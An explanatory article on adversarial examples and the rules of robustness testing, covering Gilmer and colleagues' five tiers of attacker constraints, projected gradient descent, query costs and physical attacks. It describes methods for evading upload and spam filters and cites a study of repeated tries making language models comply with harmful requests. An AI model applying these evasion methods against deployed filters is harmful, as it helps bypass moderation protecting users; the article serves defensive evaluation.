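# What an attacker may submit: five constraints on adversarial inputs and what each means for testing robustness

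## Adversarial examples and the rules a robustness test must fix

An adversarial example is an input that someone designed to make a machine learning model err. The model is usually a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new inputs. A social network, for example, might run every uploaded picture through a classifier and block those it labels prohibited. A user who crops, recolours or scribbles on a banned picture to get it past this filter has made an adversarial example, and so has a user who stages a new photograph for the same purpose. Engineers measure the filter's robustness by counting how often it errs on such pictures, and the count depends heavily on what they let the attacker submit.

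An adversarial example is an input that an attacker intentionally designs to make a model err. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, took this definition from a 2017 blog post by the machine learning researcher Ian Goodfellow and others. Goodfellow (2018), in the keynote lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, drew three consequences from it. First, an adversarial example need not be a slightly altered copy of another input. Goodfellow's photograph of an apple in a mesh bag qualifies because he chose the setting to confuse an image tagger. Second, errors are judged against the truth rather than human perception, since people are subject to optical illusions too. Third, the attack may fail. If only successful attacks counted, every model's error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition. Fenaux and Kerschbaum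 (2024), however, require success in the definition they give in *SoK*, a survey of what attackers know about their targets.

Much of the literature uses the term more narrowly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses it for inputs made by applying small, deliberately worst-case perturbations to examples from the dataset. In that sense, a user who pastes a thick border around a banned picture has not made an adversarial example, even if the filter lets the picture through. Neither sense covers tampering with the training data, known as poisoning, or attempts to copy a model, because in both senses the attacker acts after training and chooses only what to submit.

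### Goal, knowledge, action space and order of play

Gilmer and colleagues treat an attack as a move in a game between attacker and defender. A robustness figure means little until the tester has stated four rules of that game.

A robustness test must specify the attacker's goal. A targeted attack succeeds only if it produces one particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. If the social network's filter has just two labels, allowed and prohibited, the two goals are the same. But if it sorts pictures into harmless, nudity and violence, someone uploading a violent picture needs the label "harmless", because the network would still block a picture labeled as nudity. Other attackers want the system to block something it should allow. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives the case of a merchant who wants a security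 system to block a competitor's customers as intruders.

The word "targeted" can mislead readers because its meaning varies across this literature. Barreno and colleagues call an attack targeted when it concerns one particular input, such as a single spam message. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, keeps that meaning and uses "error-specific" for an attack that must produce a particular wrong label.

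In all these cases the attacker succeeds by causing a labelling error. Gilmer and colleagues caution that if the attacker can reach the same goal more easily without one, the game probably doesn't capture what matters about the system's security. For example, a user who can send the banned picture through a private channel that the filter never scans has no reason to attack the filter.

The next constraint is what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's internals and its training data. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, perhaps with a limit on the number of queries. Many levels of access fall between these, and Goodfellow complains that papers use "black box" for quite different amounts of access. An uploader who sees only whether a picture appears on the site learns a label, but would learn much more from each attempt if the filter's numerical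 score were visible. Fenaux and Kerschbaum therefore list the model's parameters, architecture, scores and labels as separate items of knowledge, and attach a count of remaining queries to the scores and labels. That count may be tiny on a real social network, which, as Gilmer and colleagues point out, might ban a user at the first pornographic upload.

An attacker who can make only a few queries can still do harm. The attacker can train a substitute model, craft images that the substitute misclassifies and submit those, because errors often carry over from one model to another. Goodfellow cites an experiment in which Liu and colleagues crafted images against four networks at a time and tested them on a fifth, which classified at most 6% of them correctly. Even an attacker with no access at all knows something useful. Biggio and Roli observe that anyone attacking an animal classifier knows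 that its training data contains pictures of animals.

The action space is the set of inputs that the attacker may submit. Sometimes the attacker must modify an existing input, called the starting point, and it matters who chooses it. A harasser who wants to get one particular photograph of a person onto the site has to start from that photograph, while a troll who wants to post any offensive picture can try a hundred different ones until one gets through. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five constraints, or tiers: an indistinguishable perturbation, a content-preserving perturbation, a non-suspicious input, a content-constrained input and an unconstrained input.

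Last, the tester must say who moves first and whether the game repeats. If the attackers move first and stick to one method, it produces a fixed distribution of pictures, and the network can collect samples and retrain the filter on them. The defender usually wins that game. If the network must deploy its filter first, the attackers can study it and adapt, which Goodfellow gives as the main reason the problem remains unsolved. A white-box test implies that the defender moves first, because the attacker needs a finished model to inspect.

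Some effort has been wasted because papers left this point unstated. Several research groups proposed detectors that identify adversarial images by their statistical traces. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner then designed attacks specifically against these detectors and defeated many of them. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that this cycle might have been avoided if each paper had said whether its detector was meant for attackers who had already committed to an attack or for those who could still respond to the detector.

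Many real games between attackers and defenders go on for years. Biggio and Roli describe how spammers began in 2005 to put their text inside attached images, where text filters could not find it. Filter makers responded with software that reads text in images, and the spammers then obscured the text with random noise. A defender who only reacts is always one round behind, so Biggio and Roli recommend simulating likely attacks before deployment.

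### Spam filters and image classifiers

Biggio and Roli date research on these attacks to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few changes could get a spam message past a linear filter and leave it readable. A linear filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total is too high. The spammer first targets the words with the largest weights, misspelling those typical of spam and adding others typical of ordinary mail. Designers responded by spreading the weight more evenly across words, which forces the spammer to alter more of them.

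Barreno and others put this work into a general scheme in 2006, and Barreno and colleagues extended it in 2010. They sort attacks along three axes:

- Causative attacks tamper with the training data, while exploratory attacks leave the trained model alone and exploit the errors it already makes.
- Integrity attacks get harmful inputs accepted, while availability attacks get harmless inputs rejected.
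- Targeted attacks concern a particular input, while indiscriminate attacks concern a broad class of them.

The troll who alters banned pictures until one passes the filter is making an exploratory, indiscriminate attack on integrity. Gilmer and colleagues describe their own taxonomy as extending the exploratory branch.

For a while, some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would resist such attacks. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov built a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, and the most aggressive evasion they could devise worked on only 0.025% of the files they tried. But they had in effect designed that evasion for linear classifiers. Biggio and colleagues instead used the gradient, which measures how fast the classifier's score changes with each input feature, to choose which features to alter and in which direction. This attack evaded nonlinear classifiers, including neural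 networks. Šrndić and Laskov later used it to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were also vulnerable. Their 2013 conclusion was an early example of a mistake that recurs throughout this subject, in which researchers treat the failure of a weak attack as evidence of robustness.

The second line of work had no security motive at first. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) wanted to understand what deep networks respond to in an image. They looked for the smallest change that would alter the label, that is, the $x'$ that minimises the distance $d(x, x')$ subject to $f(x') \neq f(x)$, where $f$ is the classifier and $x$ the original image. The changes they found were almost invisible, although according to Biggio and Roli they had expected visible changes to the background or to the objects. Goodfellow coined the term "adversarial examples" for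 these images while helping to write the paper, and the narrow sense of the term dates from then.

Searching for the smallest change that flips the label suits the study of a network's sensitivity. Biggio and Roli argue that it suits security much less well, because an attacker will use the whole allowed change to make the model confidently wrong rather than stop where the label barely flips. Under the rules that became standard for image classifiers, testers set a limit on the change and search for the worst input within it.

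### The standard rules

Under these rules the attacker receives an image $x$ with true label $y$, drawn at random from the data. The attacker may add a perturbation $\delta$ whose norm, a measure of its overall size, is at most $\epsilon$. The aim is to maximise the loss $L$, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label:

$$\delta_{adv} = \underset{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon}{\arg\max}\; L(x+\delta,\, y)$$

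The subscript $p$ indicates which norm the tester has chosen. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean distance between the two images. The images within $\epsilon$ of $x$ form a norm ball. On the social network, the attacker would be given a random picture from the filter's test set and could make each pixel a few shades lighter or darker.

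Goodfellow calls norm balls a "toy game" but defends them as a convenience for basic research. Scoring a classifier on a new image requires the true label, and paying people to label every attack image is slow and expensive. If $\epsilon$ is small enough that no change within the ball could turn one kind of object into another, each new image has the same label as the image it started from. By this reasoning, $\epsilon$ should be as large as it can be without changing the true label, whether or not a person would notice the change. Many papers nonetheless treated the norm as a proxy for visibility.

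The simplest attack within the ball, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the images of handwritten digits altered this way, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and $\epsilon = 0.25$.

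They attribute the effect to many small changes adding up. A linear model multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight and sums the results. If the attacker shifts every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. With 10,000 pixels, an average weight size of 0.1 and a shift of 0.01, the sum grows by 10, although no pixel moves by more than a hundredth of its range. They argue that neural networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness.

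Kurakin and colleagues replaced the one large step with many small ones, a refinement that Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit with better results. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made a version with random starts their main attack. Under the name projected gradient descent, and with the L-infinity norm, it runs as follows:

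1. Pick a random point inside the norm ball around $x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Wherever a pixel has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, pull it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times. Then, if time allows, start again from another random point and keep the most damaging result.

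Steps 2 to 4 make up one update, where $\Pi$ stands for the projection back into the ball:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

For digits, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01 with $\epsilon = 0.3$. They ran the attack from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no other attack that uses only gradients would do much better.

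The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\mathbf{1}\left(f(x+\delta_{adv}) = y\right)\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the model's answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. The definition uses the worst perturbation in the ball, but an attack algorithm finds only an approximation to it, so the measured accuracy is an upper bound that a better search can lower. For example, Mądry and colleagues attacked a network that classifies CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They had trained the network on the attacker's images, a defence called adversarial training, which looks for the model parameters that minimise the loss after the attacker has maximised it. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered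 photographs correctly. With $\epsilon = 8$ on the usual scale of 0 to 255, accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of projected gradient descent and 45.8% under twenty.

Other defences did far worse when re-examined. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 that proved less robust than first reported when later attacked under the standard rules. They do not expect a general solution, because computing a network's exact robustness inside a norm ball is NP-hard, which means no known method does it efficiently in every case.

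Their larger complaint is about the rules themselves. They reviewed well over fifty papers on defences, many of which never stated the rules, so they had to infer them from the evaluation protocols. Nearly all the papers gave the attacker a random starting point and allowed any change within a norm ball around it. Many cited security as their motive, but few discussed a real system or attacker at any length. Fenaux and Kerschbaum judged in 2024 that the criticism "still partially holds", but noted that attacks on image classifiers had begun to move beyond small perturbations.

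## The five constraints and how they include one another

Gilmer and colleagues derive their five tiers by asking who chooses the starting point and what condition the submitted input must meet, as judged by a human observer or a functional test. To state the answers exactly, let $I(x_0)$ be the inputs that a human cannot distinguish from a starting point $x_0$, and $C(x_0)$ the inputs with the same content as $x_0$. Let $N$ be all inputs that look real, $P$ all inputs that carry the required payload, and $U$ all inputs.

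| Tier | Starting point | What must be true of the submitted input | Allowed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Imposed, a draw from the data | A human who compares it with the starting point cannot detect a change | $I(x_0)$ |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Imposed, a draw from the data | It keeps the particular content of the starting point, however visible the change | $C(x_0)$ |
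| Non-suspicious input | The attacker's choice, or none | A human would take it for a real input | $N$ |
| Content-constrained input | The attacker's choice, or none | It carries a required kind of content or a working payload | $P$ |
| Unconstrained input | The attacker's choice, or none | Nothing | $U$ |

"Indistinguishable" here means indistinguishable from the original. A picture can look normal and still lie outside $I(x_0)$ if someone comparing it with the original would notice, for example, that a shirt has changed colour. Gilmer and colleagues also allow a weaker version, in which an observer notices the change with some probability, because some attackers benefit from making a change harder to notice but don't need it to be invisible.

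"Content" has a narrower meaning in $C(x_0)$ than in $P$. If the starting point shows a particular cat, a content-preserving change must keep that cat in the picture, but a content-constrained attacker who needs a cat can use any cat. The payload can also be something a person can't see, as with malware, which carries its payload if it still does its damage when it runs.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum restate each tier using a "distinguisher", a function with the abilities of a human or a real detection system that is meant to output 1 for adversarial inputs and 0 for harmless ones. The attacker stays within the tier if the distinguisher outputs 1 equally often for both. This definition suits $I(x_0)$ and $N$, where the attacker has to escape notice, but it fits $C(x_0)$ poorly, because people will watch a pirated boxing match even when the cropping is obvious.

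### One photograph under five rules

For example, a harasser may have to get one particular photograph of a person past a social network's filter. The indistinguishable rule lets the harasser change the pixels only if nobody could tell the two versions apart. The content-preserving rule also lets the harasser crop the photograph, tint it green or add a thick border, as long as the person remains recognisable. This looser rule is closer to what the harasser needs, because the people meant to see the photograph have no original to compare it with.

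The troll, who is satisfied with any offensive picture, works under the content-constrained rule. Here $P$ contains every picture of the prohibited kind, including ones nobody has taken yet. The harasser's photograph is one member of $P$.

The non-suspicious rule applies if a moderator looks through the uploads and removes any that seem doctored. The uploader can then stage a new scene but cannot use the green tint or the border. $N$ also contains holiday photos, which don't help the uploader get prohibited content past the filter, because the filter is right to allow them. The attacker's goal adds a condition that the tier leaves out, so the pictures useful to this uploader are those in both $N$ and $P$.

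With no constraint, the uploader may send pure static. The network does not prohibit static, so the filter makes an error only if it blocks the file. An attacker could send thousands of such files to overwhelm the network's human reviewers with false alarms.

### Which sets contain which

The table might suggest a ladder on which each tier gives the attacker more freedom than the one above it. In fact the sets form two chains that share their ends:

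$$I(x_0) \subseteq C(x_0) \subseteq P \subseteq U \qquad\qquad I(x_0) \subseteq N \subseteq U$$

An indistinguishable change preserves the content more or less by definition; Gilmer and colleagues call it "axiomatically content-preserving". If $x_0$ carries the payload, then so does every input with the same content, so $C(x_0)$ lies inside $P$. The other chain holds if $x_0$ looks real, because any input that a human cannot tell apart from it then looks real too.

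The step from $I(x_0)$ to $C(x_0)$ also depends on a human judging the content. Someone skimming a malware file would not notice one altered byte, but that byte may stop the program from running and so destroy the payload.

Neither $N$ nor $P$ contains the other. A holiday photo looks real but carries no payload, while an advertisement in garbled letters on a speckled background carries its payload but clearly looks like spam. $C(x_0)$ does not have to lie in $N$ either. For example, a pirated broadcast inside a thick border keeps all its content, but no viewer would mistake it for the original.

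Testers can use the chains to check their results. An attacker with a larger set can do everything an attacker with a smaller one can, so for the same starting points the model's true accuracy can only fall or stay level as the set grows. Gilmer and colleagues call results that go the other way "hardness inversion", such as higher reported accuracy against a white-box attacker than against a black-box one. An inversion usually means that the search for the stronger attack missed inputs that would have fooled the model. This check does not apply between $N$ and $P$. A filter might resist staged photographs better than crudely doctored ones, or the reverse, and neither result would suggest a faulty test.

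The chains hold for a fixed $x_0$. If the attacker may choose the starting point as well, some of the tiers merge:

$$\bigcup_{x_0 \in P} C(x_0) = P \qquad\qquad \bigcup_{x_0 \in N} I(x_0) = N$$

This follows because every input is indistinguishable from itself and has the same content as itself. A troll who must preserve the content of a picture, but may start from any prohibited picture, can submit anything in $P$. Likewise, an attacker who may make only invisible changes, but may start from any real-looking photograph, can submit anything in $N$ without changing a pixel. Many cases fall in between. For example, a harasser with forty photographs of the same person can submit anything in the union of forty sets $C(x_0)$, and this action space grows as the harasser collects more photographs.

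### Imposed and chosen starting points

The average error rate is a useful measure when an attacker must start from a given input. If a thousand harassers have one photograph each and the filter's robust accuracy is 70%, about 300 of them can get their photograph through. The average should cover the kind of photographs harassers have, which may differ a lot from those in the filter's test set.

Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, points out that this measure is only half a worst case. Write $e(x) = 1$ if the model errs on $x$ and 0 if it does not, and let $A(x_0)$ be the allowed changes to $x_0$. The usual error rate takes the worst change to each starting point but averages over the starting points. An attacker who can choose from a set $S$ of starting points replaces the average with a second maximum:

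$$\mathbb{E}_{x_0}\left[\max_{x \in A(x_0)} e(x)\right] \quad \text{becomes} \quad \max_{x_0 \in S}\; \max_{x \in A(x_0)} e(x)$$

The expression on the right equals 1 if the model errs on even one allowed input. When $S$ is large, practically every classifier does, so a good filter and a poor one get the same score. Testers can instead compare how hard an error is to find by measuring the number of queries, the cost or the time until the attacker first succeeds.

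Starting points differ widely in this respect. Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, ran a black-box attack on a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The easiest tenth of the images took an average of 1,522 queries each, compared with 14,828 for the whole set. An attacker cannot know beforehand which images are easiest, but can estimate this from how quickly an attack on the same image succeeds against the attacker's own substitute model, or from the score that the target returns on the first query. To obtain ten successes from a hundred images, an attacker who started with the most promising ones needed over 70% fewer queries than one who took them in random order. A test that draws its images at random would overstate the number of queries this attacker needs by several times.

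Queries also differ in price, since a selfie costs next to nothing to upload but a blocked picture can get the user banned. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore count the blocked, or flagged, queries separately:

$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}} \cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}} \cdot c_{\text{flagged}}$$

Here $c_0$ is the base cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the much larger extra cost of a flagged one. In their tests on ImageNet, with the image's original class standing in for prohibited content, the most economical attack used a median of 328 queries per image, and the classifier flagged 244 of them. If a network closed an account after three blocked uploads, that attacker would use up more than eighty accounts on one image. The base cost also matters because, according to *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), attacks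 that minimise only flagged queries can make millions of unflagged ones for every hundred flagged. Since the two costs vary from system to system, Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting both counts.

Attackers can sometimes search for a working input on their own copy of the system before they attack. Goodfellow imagines a guarded building where a face recognition system admits only people on a list, and intruders wear patterned glasses to fool it. Intruders who have to test the glasses at the gate risk arrest with each failure, so even a moderate failure rate deters them. But if they can buy the same system and test the glasses at home, they arrive with a pair that works. The average error rate is then the share of the population who could get in with the right glasses. A low rate still helps the defender a little, because the intruders must recruit someone who has both a suitable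 face and the skills for the job.

### The test set attack

An attacker who can choose the starting input may not need to change it. In the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary, unmodified inputs until the model misclassifies one. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes misclassified clean images as adversarial examples with zero perturbation. Under the broad definition, such an image is an adversarial example if an attacker chose it to cause the error.

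The attack takes no expertise. Gilmer and colleagues collected examples from Twitter users who had fooled Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. Some dressed up a dachshund, but others simply photographed a granola bar or a traffic cone.

If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

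With a test error of 1%, the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 tries and a 99% chance within 459. Goodfellow gives the example of a detector of faked images that is 99% accurate. A forger who wants to damage a politician can upload many fakes from anonymous accounts and see which ones the detector misses. The forger needs only one to get through, and passing the detector makes that fake more credible than it would be if there were no detector.

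The same formula applies to modified inputs, with $p$ equal to one minus the robust accuracy. Against a model with 70% robust accuracy, an attacker succeeds 30% of the time with one starting point, 83% with five and 97% with ten. The best published defences do only slightly better. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 98 defended CIFAR10 models from RobustBench, a public ranking, tested with changes of up to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. The most robust has 75.28% robust accuracy, which gives an attacker with ten starting points a 94% chance of success.

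That model also classifies only 93.6% of unaltered photographs correctly, against 99.5% for the best undefended model. An attacker submitting unaltered photographs would therefore need about 16 tries on average to find an error in the defended model and 200 in the undefended one. Gilmer and colleagues stress this loss of accuracy, which many of the defences they reviewed share. The defence still has some value, since small perturbations defeat undefended models almost every time. How to weigh errors on unaltered photographs against errors on perturbed ones depends on which attackers the defender expects.

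*Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem* (2018) replies to this criticism that designers know a model's test accuracy before they deploy it and can reject a model that falls short, but have no such control over its errors on adversarial inputs. The reply is partly right, because a designer who knows the error rate can limit the number of tries accordingly. But the same paper cites a finding that accuracy dropped by 4 to 10 percentage points when researchers drew fresh images from the same database, so designers know the error rate less well than the reply implies.

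An attacker who finds one mistake can submit it again and again. Goodfellow calculates the effect for a CIFAR10 classifier with 2% test error and an attacker who may submit 10,000 images. Finding a mistake takes $1/r$ tries on average, where $r$ is the error rate, so here it takes 50. The attacker then submits that same image for all the remaining tries, which brings the classifier's error rate over all 10,000 submissions to 99.51%. To keep that rate to 5%, the classifier would need a test error of about 0.01%.

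Gilmer and colleagues conclude that defenders should reduce ordinary test error. Goodfellow, a co-author of that paper, doubts that this can be enough, because any fixed model with an error rate above zero can be exploited for as long as it stays in service. Randomising the answers does not help much, because once the troll has found a picture that the filter passes more often than not, they can keep sending it. Goodfellow argues for models that keep changing after deployment and illustrates the idea with one that stores every input and does not classify repeats. The example is deliberately crude. An attacker could get around it by adding a little noise to each copy, and the model would also leave legitimate repeats unclassified, such as one email sent to many people.

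The attack is weaker when the attacker needs one particular wrong label. As a rough estimate, Goodfellow divides $r$ by the number of classes, which raises the average search on CIFAR10 from 50 tries to 500. The search becomes hopeless for speech recognition, where every possible sentence is a separate output. A filter with only two labels isn't protected in this way, because it has only one wrong label to give.

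### Where independence fails

The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success and that a failed try gives the attacker no information about the next one. Real attacks violate these assumptions, and can succeed more or less often than the formula predicts.

If a filter has 70% robust accuracy and the attack already finds the best allowed change, the attack works on 30% of photographs and never on the others. A harasser with a single photograph therefore has a 30% chance of success, however many times they try it. The 97% chance of at least one success applies only to ten photographs that are different enough from one another, so ten frames from one video are not much better than one.

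With a weaker or partly random attack, repeated tries do help, but by less than the average success rate suggests. Suppose that the chance of success on a single try is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across starting points. The average is 50%, and putting 0.5 into the formula predicts that one starting point in a thousand will survive ten tries. The true share is

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^{10}\, dp = \frac{1}{11}$$

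or about 9%, because the hard starting points survive long after the easy ones have gone.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in attempts to make language models comply with harmful requests. They used data on 159 requests, each tried many times with random variations. For any single request, the chance that every try had failed shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average success rate across all requests rose much more slowly, and its negative logarithm followed a power law, $a k^{-b}$, where $k$ is the number of tries and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the model. The exception was Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. The attackers got it to comply with every request within their budget of tries, so there were no very hard requests to slow the average down.

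Robustness also varies between classes. In a test reported in *WAT* (2023), a well-known defence, TRADES, had an average robust accuracy of 46% on CIFAR10 but only 23% on its worst class. An attacker whose starting points all come from that class succeeds within two tries 95% of the time, while the average would suggest 79%. The weakest class also tends to be the same across models. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, computed a guaranteed minimum robustness for each class in 17 defended CIFAR10 models and found that cats had the lowest in 76% of them. A troll does not draw pictures equally from all categories, so for an upload filter the figure for each prohibited category is more useful than the overall one.

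The attacker may also learn from failures and move on to more promising pictures, as in the experiments of Suya and colleagues, and so succeed sooner than the formula predicts. The defender, here the network, may also respond to a few blocked uploads by banning the account, which prevents later tries, or by retraining the filter, which means later tries are made against a different model.

### What the attacker can physically produce

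The five tiers specify what a human or a functional test must find true of an input, but not whether the attacker can produce it. Gilmer and colleagues call constraints on what the attacker can produce "somewhat orthogonal" to their taxonomy. If $R$ is the set of inputs the attacker can submit to the model, the action space is the intersection of $R$ with the tier's set.

For someone uploading a file, $R$ contains every possible image, since the uploader controls each pixel. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) uses the term "digital attack" for this kind of direct access to the model's input and "physical attack" for attacks that must go through a camera or another sensor. Holding a printed picture up to a live-stream camera is a physical attack. The printer, lighting and angle limit what reaches the filter, but the rule about content is the same as for an uploaded file.

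An attack in the unconstrained tier can still face a physical constraint. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition may show it anything, so the attack is unconstrained. But some phones also measure depth, and to fool those the thief has to build an object with the right shape.

Gilmer and colleagues argue that a disguised attacker's own face is a starting point only if the defender sees it before the disguise goes on. Otherwise nobody compares the disguise with the face, and someone in a convincing mask is submitting a non-suspicious input that is hard to make.

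Looking real and being possible to make are separate properties. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) studies vehicle-roof stickers meant to fool a camera looking almost straight down. Earlier work on printed attacks, including the patterned glasses, penalised colours outside a fixed reference palette. The 2026 study instead measures which colours a particular printer can produce on a particular material and restricts the search for an attack to those. A sticker that uses only printable colours can still look absurd, and a natural-looking one may need a colour the printer cannot produce. For software, *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) similarly treats the transformations available to the attacker as a constraint separate from preserved function and plausibility.

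Attacks that work on a model alone may also fail on the complete system around it. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports how published attacks performed against the sign recognition systems in commercial cars. Some attacks succeeded every time against particular functions, but the overall success rate was much lower than results on academic models had suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep detected signs in memory. To hide a stop sign from such a car, an attacker has to prevent detection throughout the approach, because a single correct reading can defeat the attack.

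## Indistinguishable perturbations: human vision and norm balls

In the first tier, a human who compares the submitted input with the starting point must be unable to tell which is which. Psychologists test this with a forced-choice experiment. A participant sees both pictures in random order and must say which one is the altered version. There is no "don't know" button, so someone who sees no difference has to guess and will be right half the time. The change is indistinguishable if

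$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Forcing participants to choose between pictures keeps differences in their caution from affecting the results. If experimenters only ask whether a single picture looks altered, one participant may say yes at the slightest doubt and another only when certain, even if both see equally well.

No experiment can show that the probability is exactly one half. Over 100 answers, someone who is guessing will usually get between 40 and 60 right, and so might someone whose true rate is 55%. With 10,000 answers, the margin shrinks to about one percentage point. A tester can only report that people do no better than some stated rate, which matches the weaker version of the tier that Gilmer and colleagues allow.

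Gilmer and colleagues point out that this rate varies with how much time observers have and how much they want to find a difference. A moderator who gives each upload one second will miss changes that a photographer looking for stolen work would find by switching back and forth between two files. Anyone claiming indistinguishability therefore needs to state the viewing time, the display and what the observers knew.

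*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) includes a survey of 330 people that gives a rough idea of how large a perturbation must be for people to notice it. Each participant judged ten bird photographs in five versions, one unaltered and four in which an attack had changed pixel values by up to 1, 2, 4 or 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. Participants did poorly at 1 and 2. They spotted the perturbation more than half the time at 4 and over 80% of the time at 8. They saw the pictures one at a time, so people with the original beside them might do better. But the instructions had shown them what perturbations look like, which a casual viewer would not know.

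The usual limits in robustness tests are 8 for CIFAR10 and 4 for ImageNet. On bird pictures like these, which were 224 pixels wide, both limits allow changes that a prepared viewer will often notice. This may not hold for CIFAR10, whose photographs are only 32 pixels wide.

### Perturbations that sway people

People can notice a perturbation without being misled by it, and vice versa. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar et al., 2018) tested whether images crafted to fool neural networks also mislead people. The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast noise patterns, and then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32, enough to be visible on the screen. To make the perturbations more likely to mislead people,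 the experimenters optimised them against ten networks at once and gave each network an extra first layer that blurred the image roughly as the eye does.

People made more mistakes on the perturbed pictures than on the originals. Since any noise makes a picture harder to recognise, the experimenters added two controls:

- They turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. This kept the amount of noise the same but broke its alignment with the image. People made fewer mistakes on these pictures than on the properly aligned ones, although the difference was only borderline for spiders and snakes.
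- They showed a picture of something else entirely, such as an aeroplane, with a slightly stronger perturbation towards "dog" or "cat". Neither button was correct, but people chose the class that the perturbation favoured more than half the time.

The same perturbations generally did not mislead people who could look for as long as they liked.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used much smaller perturbations. In one experiment, 389 participants saw two versions of the same picture side by side, one perturbed towards, for example, "cat" and the other towards "truck". They had to choose the more cat-like one, even if the picture showed neither, such as a picture of an omelette. With changes of at most 2 out of 255, they chose the version perturbed towards the class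 they were asked about 52% of the time. A neural network not used to craft the images did so 85.3% of the time. The effect on people grew as the perturbations increased to 16, but even then they made few mistakes when classifying a single picture.

An effect of two percentage points would hardly matter to a moderator, but it matters for the definition. If both versions were strictly indistinguishable from the original, they would also be indistinguishable from each other, and people could only answer questions about them at chance. So even some changes of 2 out of 255 fall outside $I(x_0)$ on the strictest reading. A usable test has to tolerate a small advantage over chance.

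### Where norm balls go wrong

Testers use the norm ball as a proxy for $I(x_0)$ to avoid showing every candidate image to people. It is a poor proxy because it excludes some changes that people can barely see and includes some that alter what the picture shows.

Gilmer and colleagues give the example of moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel. Take a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels whose left half is black and right half white. The shift turns one column of 100 pixels from white to black. The largest change to any pixel is therefore 255, when the standard limit is 8. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the L2 distance is $\sqrt{100} = 10$, whereas changing every pixel by the full 8 levels gives

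$$\sqrt{10{,}000 \times (8/255)^2} \approx 3.1$$

By either measure the shift is far larger than the standard test allows, yet few people would notice it. Counting changed pixels does not help with an ordinary photograph either, because a shift alters nearly all of them.

A larger $\epsilon$ would allow the shift, but it would also allow conspicuous changes. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison by the image-quality researchers Wang and Bovik in which several distorted pictures lie at the same L2 distance from an original. Some look almost identical to it and others look badly damaged. No single radius can separate visible changes from invisible ones if both occur at the same distance.

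The ball can also contain pictures of something else. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call these invariance-based adversarial examples. In the usual attack, the true label stays the same and the model's answer changes. Here the true label changes and the model's answer stays the same. If $O(x)$ is the label that people give to $x$, the attacker looks for an $x'$ such that

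$$\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon, \qquad O(x') \ne O(x), \qquad f(x') = f(x)$$

The standard test counts such a model as correct, because it compares the answer with the label of the starting point.

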